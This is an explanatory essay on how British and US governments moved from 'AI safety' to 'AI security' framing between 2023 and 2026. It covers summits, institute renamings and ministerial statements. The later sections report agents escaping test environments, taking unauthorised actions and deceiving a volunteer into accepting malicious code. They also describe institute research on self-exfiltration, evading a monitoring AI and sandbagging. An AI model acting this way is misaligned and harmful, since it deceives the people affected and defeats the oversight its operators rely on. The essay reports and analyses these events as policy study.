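# From AI safety to AI security: how governments' framing of AI risk changed, and what it means for extinction warnings

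## How extinction risk entered government language in 2023

In 2023 governments began to speak publicly about the chance that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and a few leaders mentioned human extinction. They called preventing such harm "AI safety". From early 2025 British and American officials turned away from that phrase, with the British moving towards "AI security". In 2026 the fear that people might lose control of AI returned to official statements, mostly as a matter of national security. How much governments changed what they do, as well as their vocabulary, matters directly for extinction messaging, which is advocacy that tells politicians or the public in plain words that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

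Existential risk (x-risk) includes human extinction, its most extreme form, and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The concern is mainly about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains). Harm can come from misuse, when a person deliberately uses AI to cause it, or from loss of control, when AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot correct or stop them. Loss of control has been discussed since the early days of computer science, as the House of Lords Library notes, but has drawn particular attention only recently.

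### Frames, and two official words

To frame an issue is to choose which problem, cause and remedy to emphasize. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes how testers at a government institute in London sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. One official might call that a faulty product and tell the company to fix it. Another might call it a terrorism problem and pass it to the intelligence services. Someone else might take it as evidence that nobody, including the developer, can reliably control these systems, and conclude that development should slow down. The facts are the same in each case, but the cause blamed and the department given responsibility are different.

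"Safety" and "security" are frames of this kind, and their official meanings have changed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of Britain's testing body, gives working definitions of both. AI safety meant preventing practically any harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to one person or to the whole world, including physical, psychological, social and economic harm. This covered both biased benefits algorithms and extinction. AI security was much narrower and meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, such as a hacker stealing a model.

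In 2023 "AI security" meant protecting AI itself. Since 2025 the British government has used the phrase for protecting the country and its citizens from AI-related threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This newer meaning can still include loss of control. In a ministerial statement of February 2025, the government warned that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves" (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). Readers can therefore learn rather little from a switch between "safety" and "security" without checking which risks the government includes under each word.

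Officials' wording on AI risk, public bodies' remits and their legal powers can each change separately. A remit is what a body has instructions to work on, and its powers are what the law lets it compel. A government can drop the word "extinction" while its scientists go on testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, read out an extinction warning but declined to legislate.

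### From Downing Street to the Royal Society

The British government referred to existential threats from AI six days before the scientists issued their warning. On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the three chief executives.

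On 30 May all three signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The one-sentence statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times reported more than 350 signatories in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, as well as Bill Gates, a US congressman and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

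The Center wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. As a frame, though, the sentence contains little beyond a problem and two comparisons that suggest how seriously to take it. It doesn't describe how extinction would happen, and its only remedy is to make the matter a priority. That probably helps explain the breadth of the list, since the people building the technology could sign without being asked to stop. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went somewhat further and called for guardrails, institutions and an international effort like the one against nuclear war, but campaigners still quote the sentence alone to politicians.

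Sunak also quoted the extinction sentence at the Royal Society on 26 October, according to the transcript in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He began with chemical and biological weapons, moved on to terrorists and criminals, and ended with "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the sentence at that point, then immediately offered reassurance. He said that this was not a risk people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very grave and the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

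This was a fair reading of the advice Sunak had. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a Government Office for Science paper published alongside the speech, drew on more than 50 experts and was labelled "not a statement of government policy". It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. It also reported that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, because a system would have to outpace countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and stop anyone from switching it off. The paper cautioned that many of those predicting near-term human-level AI had a commercial interest in it. That caution applies at least in part to Sunak's appeal to the developers' own warnings.

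Security was also part of the government's framing from the start. One of the papers released with the speech drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Sunak argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and he therefore made the case for a public testing body. But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible rules for something they did not yet fully understand.

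### One word at Bletchley, another in London

The following week Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a joint declaration on 1 November. The countries included both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, France, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and then turns to human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. It does not discuss frontier AI until the fourth paragraph, which contains the warning "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The word "catastrophic" appears only once, and "extinction" and "existential" never appear. Instead of "loss of control", the text refers to "unintended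 issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Getting the United States and China to agree that AI might do catastrophic and unintended harm was an achievement few would have expected a year earlier, and it was not a snub to those who had warned of extinction. But a catastrophe can be a pandemic or a failed power grid, so a government could accept the word without taking any position on whether AI might end the human species. The commitments were just as easy to accept. The signatories resolved to cooperate, encouraged developers to be transparent, and agreed to build policies that could differ from country to country.

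The word "existential" did appear in Bletchley's side papers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries of the first day's roundtables. In the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, participants held that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future models. The summary repeats the Government Office for Science's sentence on this almost word for word but omits the qualification that many experts thought such a risk highly unlikely. It also raises the possibility of "a pause" in some aspects of frontier development. The summary of another session refers instead to an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. These summaries contain the summit's strongest language, but no government signed them, and Britain published them as chair of the summit and expressly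 not as policy.

Kamala Harris, the US vice president, broadened the word "existential" in the same way as the democracy roundtable, but in a much more prominent setting. Speaking at the US embassy in London on 1 November, she acknowledged that some AI threats "could endanger the very existence of humanity". Her examples, in the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), were large cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. Both involve misuse, and she did not mention loss of control. She then turned to people AI was already harming. She asked of an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, a father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation. She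 concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

There is a decent argument for Harris's broader definition of safety. She did not deny the larger danger, and a definition that leaves out present victims is hard to defend to voters. But when one word covers both a cancelled insurance plan and human extinction, people can't tell which of the two a government means to work on. Britain's national academies avoided this problem. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called for action on both immediate harms and longer-term concerns, and used "existential risk" only for the latter.

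### Two institutes without a regulator's powers

The fear of losing control had more influence on what public bodies had to study. The UK institute (AISI) grew out of an existing government taskforce with £100 million in funding, and in November 2023 it received four priorities for its tests: help with weapons and cybercrime, harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of control. On loss of control, the UK government wanted evaluators to measure whether a model can deceive its operators, replicate on its own or adapt when people try to intervene. They might also track whether AI systems can help build more powerful ones. This made extinction risk a subject for practical testing, under a minister who wanted to move the discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical". She used the word "existential" once in her foreword, to describe AI's upsides.

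The founding paper states that "The Institute is not a regulator". The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It could test models only if companies gave it access, which they had pledged to do for the taskforce and which the government would "seek" for the institute. The body, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, still depends on the companies' consent to test their models. As of May 2026, The New York Times reported, it had no regulatory power and received no information about how developers train their top models. But its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and companies used the findings to strengthen their systems. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave its unreleased model Mythos for safety testing.

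In her London speech, Harris also announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models. The institute was part of the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023). The United States came closer than Britain to imposing requirements on developers. Harris said that under an executive order President Biden had signed two days earlier, developers "will be required to submit" the results of safety tests to the government.

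That duty to report was an exception to the voluntary pattern, but a limited one, because it did not require a model to be withdrawn after a bad result. It also rested on an executive order, and Harris herself asked for legislation to follow. Donald Trump rescinded the order as one of his first acts on returning to office in 2025 (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

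### Seoul, May 2024

By the second summit, the language was already milder. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The same governments had joined a statement on testing at Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The Seoul declaration's title lists safety alongside innovation and inclusivity. Its text no longer includes the word "catastrophic", and "existential" and "extinction" remain absent.

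Yet on the next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described loss of control more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had, even though Seoul's language was less alarming overall. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised severe risks from models able or inclined "to evade human oversight", whether by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards or replicating without permission. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris. China attended but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service.

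The leaders also endorsed cooperation between safety institutes. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they expressed only a "shared ambition to develop" an international network of these institutes. The headline of UKTIN's copy of the British announcement, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes a firmer commitment.

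Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA preserves. Each promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Of everything governments obtained in these twelve months, this commitment comes closest to a remedy proportionate to the warning of May 2023. It is entirely voluntary, however, and companies set their own thresholds after taking advice, decide for themselves whether they have crossed one, and may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Bengio welcomed the promise in the UK government's *Historic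 first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that it would "obviously" need regulation alongside it.

Some regulation came later, from California and the European Union rather than from the summits or the two institutes. Every signatory had promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with such policies as of December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai are not on the list, and under the commitments, governments cannot make them publish.

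## The Paris summit, Vance's speech and the renaming of the UK institute

The third global summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French hosts had named it the AI Action Summit before Donald Trump returned to office. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI. France let in more than 1,000 people, while Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100. France also announced investment commitments of over €109 billion.

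### The Paris statement

Caroli also writes that AI safety "seems to have disappeared" from the summit's official documents, which is a slight exaggeration. In the final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories want AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". But they hardly mention what people need protection from. The word "risks" occurs once, in connection with "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the statement doesn't mention "catastrophic" harm, frontier AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity or the problem of control. It covers digital divides, energy use, jobs and market concentration instead. The practical measures include a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories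 to study how AI affects employment.

Canada's copy of the Paris statement lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, about twice as many as at Bletchley. Caroli counts 61 in all. China, India and France signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from Canada's list.

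A British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The declaration never mentions national security, but that is not a very convincing reason to refuse to sign, since governments routinely sign declarations they consider thin. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. PYMNTS, a business news site, cites a British government source who was concerned about specific language that Britain could not amend, so the government may have objected to something in the text as well as to what it left out.

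The Law Gazette reported that the Americans gave no reasons, so every account of their motives is inference. Caroli cites reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Fortune (2025) suggests they also objected to the references to international governance, which an administration hostile to regulation was unlikely to endorse.

Neither refusal to sign shows a lack of concern about extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on those risks, had urged countries not to sign because it thought the statement vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the whole summit a "missed opportunity". Loss of control was discussed in Paris, but at side events, where Yoshua Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report, for which he had led a survey of the evidence.

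### What Vance said about safety

JD Vance addressed the leaders on 11 February, on his first foreign trip as US vice president. Near the start of his *Remarks* (2025), he said he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which he treated as the theme of an earlier summit. He then promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that his government would avoid excessive regulation, and that AI would stay free of "ideological bias" and create jobs.

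Seven minutes into his speech, at the end of a passage about electricity, Vance delivered its most widely quoted line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He added that building power plants and chip factories would win it. He was complaining about what governments focus on. He never argued that AI could not cause a catastrophe, and he did not mention extinction or biological weapons, even to dismiss them.

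Vance's one real argument about safety rules was that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market. He said that when "a massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, leaders should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

Vance's concern has some merit. The heads of three leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement of 2023, and a large firm can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a start-up. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who thinks some safety regulation is reasonable, agrees in *Emergency blog post* that governments should be wary of capture by industry. But a person's motive for giving a warning doesn't show whether the warning is true. Hinton and Bengio, who ran no AI company, also signed, while the leaders of Meta, an incumbent, did not. A well-designed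 law could also address Vance's concern, since one that bound only the largest developers would do little to protect incumbents.

Vance then moved directly from safety regulation to "ahistorical social agendas", citing image generators that depicted George Washington as black. Earlier he had attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection. These complaints have little to do with losing control of an AI system. But officials had defined AI safety so broadly in 2023 that a politician who disliked the work on bias could reject the term altogether.

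Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and called such weapons "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones. He said people might think of AI as dangerous too, and that his enthusiasm for it did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". Brundage thought this was in some respects stronger than a leaked draft of the summit statement, because Vance had at least acknowledged that there was something to worry about. That reading is generous, since Vance's remark included no specific risk or commitment. But the sabre comparison suggests that he had misuse in mind, because a sword's danger depends on who holds it. He had already promised to guard American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to keep threatening AI capabilities away from adversaries. Loss of control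 had no obvious place in this security framing, because a sword can't escape its owner.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of precautionary regulation. The speech did not change American developers' legal duties. Their duty to report safety tests had already ended when Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

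### What changed at the British institute

On 14 February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

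Ten days later, Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also reported a new instruction for the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He ended with a risk missing from the original announcement, that the models themselves might cause harm as well as the people misusing them, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore" such risks.

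*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute's staff published under the new name, confirms that the institute kept loss of control as a research topic. The agenda is better evidence of what the institute works on than a minister's closing paragraph.

| Subject | Kyle's announcement and letter, February 2025 | Research agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | Dropped, with bias left to other programmes | Not a research area |
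| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Added, with a new team working with the Home Office | "Criminal misuse" |
| Defence and intelligence partners | Given new prominence | Listed as partners |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Kept | "Dual-use science" and "cyber misuse" |
| Loss of control | Absent from the announcement, present in the letter | "Autonomous systems" |
| Wider harm to society | Not mentioned, apart from bias | "Societal resilience" and "human influence" |

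The section on autonomous systems is more alarming than anything the leaders signed in Paris. The researchers write that models may increasingly be able to "autonomously cause catastrophic harms", and they plan to study whether models would try to "permanently circumvent human control". They had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. One task requires a model to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) while doing a legitimate job, without another AI noticing. The researchers also wanted to detect "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test so that testers underestimate it.

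The institute also continued to study harm to society, although the announcement alone suggested a narrower remit. Its agenda describes "societal resilience" as new for 2025, and the topic covers overreliance on AI, labour market upheaval and the mass spread of AI-generated content. MLex and Birtwistle interpreted the change differently, and each was right about part of the remit. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described it as a broadening, from existential risks to everyday crimes such as fraud. Birtwistle thought the remit had narrowed, and said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed. He also warned that inaction on bias could turn the public against AI.

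Kyle insisted in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". He went further in a ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), saying that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is roughly true of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not of the whole remit. Rishi Sunak had said in 2023 that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The defence link may be less new than it looked. According to the announcement, the institute was about to partner with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, but according to Kyle's letter, the two were already collaborating closely.

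The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, objected to this link. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. She warned that officials might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and approve systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle had already said in the original announcement that the work would not change, but that did not address her concern about independence. The same press release included a new agreement between the government and Anthropic, whose models the UK institute tests. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, but the same government was now both promoting the company's products and checking them for danger.

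### CAISI and the international network

On 3 June 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long. The centre's main tasks nevertheless concerned national security. It was to evaluate American and foreign models, look for hidden "backdoors" in adversaries' systems, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

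The statement does not mention loss of control. "Such as" leaves the list of risks open, so the centre's staff were free to study it, but "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for a danger that, on most accounts, lies mainly in systems nobody has built yet. By the time anyone can demonstrate it fully, it may be too late to respond. The omission is the clearest difference between the two renamings, since the British institute had a team working on loss of control. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the American change marked a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and competitiveness. That seems right about the centre's remit, but there was little to change in its powers, because CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, much as the British institute does.

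The network of institutes that governments had hoped for at Seoul began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founders wanted it to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the same ten members, including the United States, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The official explanation, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is that the science of evaluation must keep pace with the technology. In that document, "safety" appears only in the network's old name, and "risk" doesn't appear. Technical cooperation has continued under the new name. The members have since met in Seoul and produced a document on good testing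 practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

### Why the language changed

Growth is the best-documented motive. It appears in the title of the British press release, and Kyle described the renaming as a way of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". The reasoning was that people will use AI if they trust it, and will trust it if the government deals with the worst dangers. Axios (2025) quotes him calling AI a technology to "supercharge, not suppress". The aim of growth explains why ministers wanted to sound less worried, but not why they picked "security", since a safety institute can reassure the public just as well.

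National security was the other stated motive, and foreign competition probably strengthened it. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* opens with the surprise of ChatGPT and then of DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. In his ministerial statement, Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and added that Britain had to examine all models, wherever they came from. Four months later, Lutnick gave CAISI a similar interest in foreign systems.

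Vance's speech is very unlikely to have caused the renaming, because a new Home Office team and an agreement with Anthropic take longer than three days to arrange. But many people assumed that Britain was simply following Washington, and British officials had had time to adapt since Trump's election in November. The best evidence for American influence is the promise to stay away from freedom of speech. Sunak had put misinformation within the institute's scope, but studying misinformation is very different from policing what people say. Few Britons can have suspected a team of AI testers of censorship, whereas Vance and Lutnick both complained of censorship. This evidence is circumstantial. Downing Street told the BBC that its decision not to sign the Paris declaration "isn't about the US", and Keir Starmer's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to Silicon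 UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. Neither denial addresses the renaming.

The only evidence for lobbying as a cause is praise from business groups. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal to sign in Paris, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift". These statements don't show whether businesses had asked for what they praised or were just pleased by it. The chief executive of Anthropic, the company with the most visible stake on the day, had just criticised the Paris summit and wanted more attention paid to risk.

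Some of those who worried about extreme risks accepted the new name. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that the institute's title might change but insisted that "the work needs to go on", as the group's spokesman Chris MacKenzie reports in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. Ministers may have chosen "security" to protect the institute, giving up the topics that annoyed Washington so that the research on loss of control could continue. The research agenda fits that explanation well, but it would look much the same if ministers had cared mainly about growth and crime and had left the scientists to continue their existing work. Kyle did not give protecting the institute as a motive in the announcement, the letter or the ministerial statement, though a minister with that plan would have had good reason to keep quiet about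 it.

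## How loss of control returned to government statements as a security issue

Vance's speech in Paris left out the danger of losing control of AI, but eight months later Sir Ken McCallum, director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, raised it. In his annual speech on threats to Britain, on 16 October 2025, he described terrorists who use AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and states that use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He said MI5 also had to prepare for "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

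McCallum told his audience that he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering, and that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". But he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the possibility, and British spies had already begun work on it, according to The Independent.

When Sunak quoted the extinction warning in 2023, he relied on the word of developers with products to sell. MI5 doesn't sell AI models, but its job is to look for threats, so McCallum's warning is better evidence of what the British state was prepared to worry about than of how likely the danger is. The warning also changed how AI was framed as a security issue. Vance had compared AI to a sabre, dangerous only in the wrong hands, while McCallum treated the AI system itself as a possible adversary, which made loss of control part of an intelligence agency's ordinary work.

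The UK institute was still studying "how AI could undermine human control", as Kyle had said in Munich when he renamed it. In October 2025, a second, much older part of the state also took an interest.

### Ministers' answers before the summer of 2026

Members of Parliament and peers soon began asking ministers what they planned to do. On 29 October a peer asked which powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Baroness Lloyd replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". She pointed to existing law on data protection, competition and equality, none of which has much to do with an AI system escaping its operators' control. She promised "further steps where required" but named no new power.

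In December an MP repeated, almost word for word, McCallum's phrase about non-human, autonomous systems in a written question. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that loss of control was "taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". In the same reply he cited the Alignment Project, a fund of up to £15 million for research into making AI systems reliably follow human values.

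Another MP then asked how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan's reply of 5 March 2026, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeated the line about experts and raised the fund to £27 million, but gave no definition. This matters in practice because MI5, the cyber agency and the UK institute may disagree about whether loss of control has happened, and who should respond, if each defines it differently. Narayan added that the government would legislate "where needed", if there was evidence of serious gaps.

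The government was also cautious in the House of Lords. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that on 26 January it told peers that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could build it. Three days later a minister said that the UK institute had tested more than 30 models by working closely with the companies, and that the government thought this "the best way to proceed". The same minister acknowledged that speakers had referred "many times" that day to AI's ability to evade human control, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

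In May, Narayan told MPs that the government had three ways of making AI development responsible: expertise inside the state, a private industry to check AI products, and regulation "at the point of use". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that an MP then cited warnings of "existential risks" on a par with nuclear or biological threats. Regulation at the point of use applies to the organisation that uses a model, such as a bank or hospital. This works well enough for a biased lending algorithm but badly for loss of control, because a system could escape its operators' control inside the developer's own laboratory, before it has any customers.

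Ministers kept attributing the concern about loss of control to "many experts", though some of those experts worked for the government. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the government's AI Security Institute, said that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Loss of control stopped being purely hypothetical in July and early August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had got out of test environments and affected outside organisations. One of these was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

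Days later the British government's own testers made a similar disclosure. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of 4 August describes a cybersecurity exercise that staff ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* puts the number of separate actions at 19. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code for open-source software, but the volunteer refused. The institute knew of no real-world harm, but said publicly that it had never before seen unprompted "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports.

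Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because the testers had deliberately made the conditions permissive and switched off some safety filters. They contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and since people could still stop the agents, this was not loss of control in the full sense. But the deception came from the system, and the people in charge were government scientists trying to make AI safer, not criminals or a hostile state.

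Officials' language changed quickly. McCallum had talked about future systems that "may" evade control. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, was describing events that had just happened when he spoke of models "carrying out unsanctioned actions" and showing "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet" (quoted in UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*). The NCSC also advised organisations to make sure they could "pull the plug" on an agent that behaved unexpectedly.

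That was advice, and the government did not change its policy on testing. Narayan defended the voluntary system in early August while declining to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Britain's data regulator said it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Its legal powers concern personal data, so they apply to a runaway agent only if the agent mishandles such data.

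Chi Onwurah, the committee chair to whom Kyle had explained the renaming, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what duty companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### Narayan's October measures

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. On 12 October Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He spoke about crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and called for machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". Nine months earlier the government had told peers that people disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable.

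That day the government also finally defined loss of control, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), as the risk that "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The definition is fairly loose, since it would cover the summer's incidents and does not specify whether people can regain control afterwards.

The accompanying measures were mostly commitments to make plans. Officials would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which might unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. They would look at how to identify and report near misses, a question Onwurah had raised in September. They would also "explore strengthening" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control.

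The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Unless ministers widen it considerably, a loss-of-control clause would mainly require organisations such as hospitals and water companies to withstand a rogue AI system, without requiring developers to refrain from building one. Covering data centres could bring the law closer to developers, who train and run their models there, but ministers have not proposed using it that way.

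Narayan told developers, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which is slightly stronger than March's "where needed". But this advice to developers was not binding and concerned release, while the agents that caused trouble in July were still in testing.

He began the speech by saying that early laws against child labour achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate with just four inspectors. He took this to show the value of expert institutions, and he praised the UK institute's hundred or more technical staff in the same spirit. But the comparison works against him, because those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, whereas the institute has no right of entry despite its far greater expertise.

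The Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute showed how much this matters. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The government said on 12 October that the institute was now evaluating the newest generation of models, after work with "leading AI developers and the US Government". That wording suggests access took some negotiating, possibly with Washington as well as the companies.

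### The institute's letter and Burnham's evidence

The clearest official warning came in a four-page letter to Burnham, dated 29 November, from the UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. He asked them to publish it the next day. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies already use AI to help make their next models, and the directors wrote that the fully automated version "has come a lot closer in recent months".

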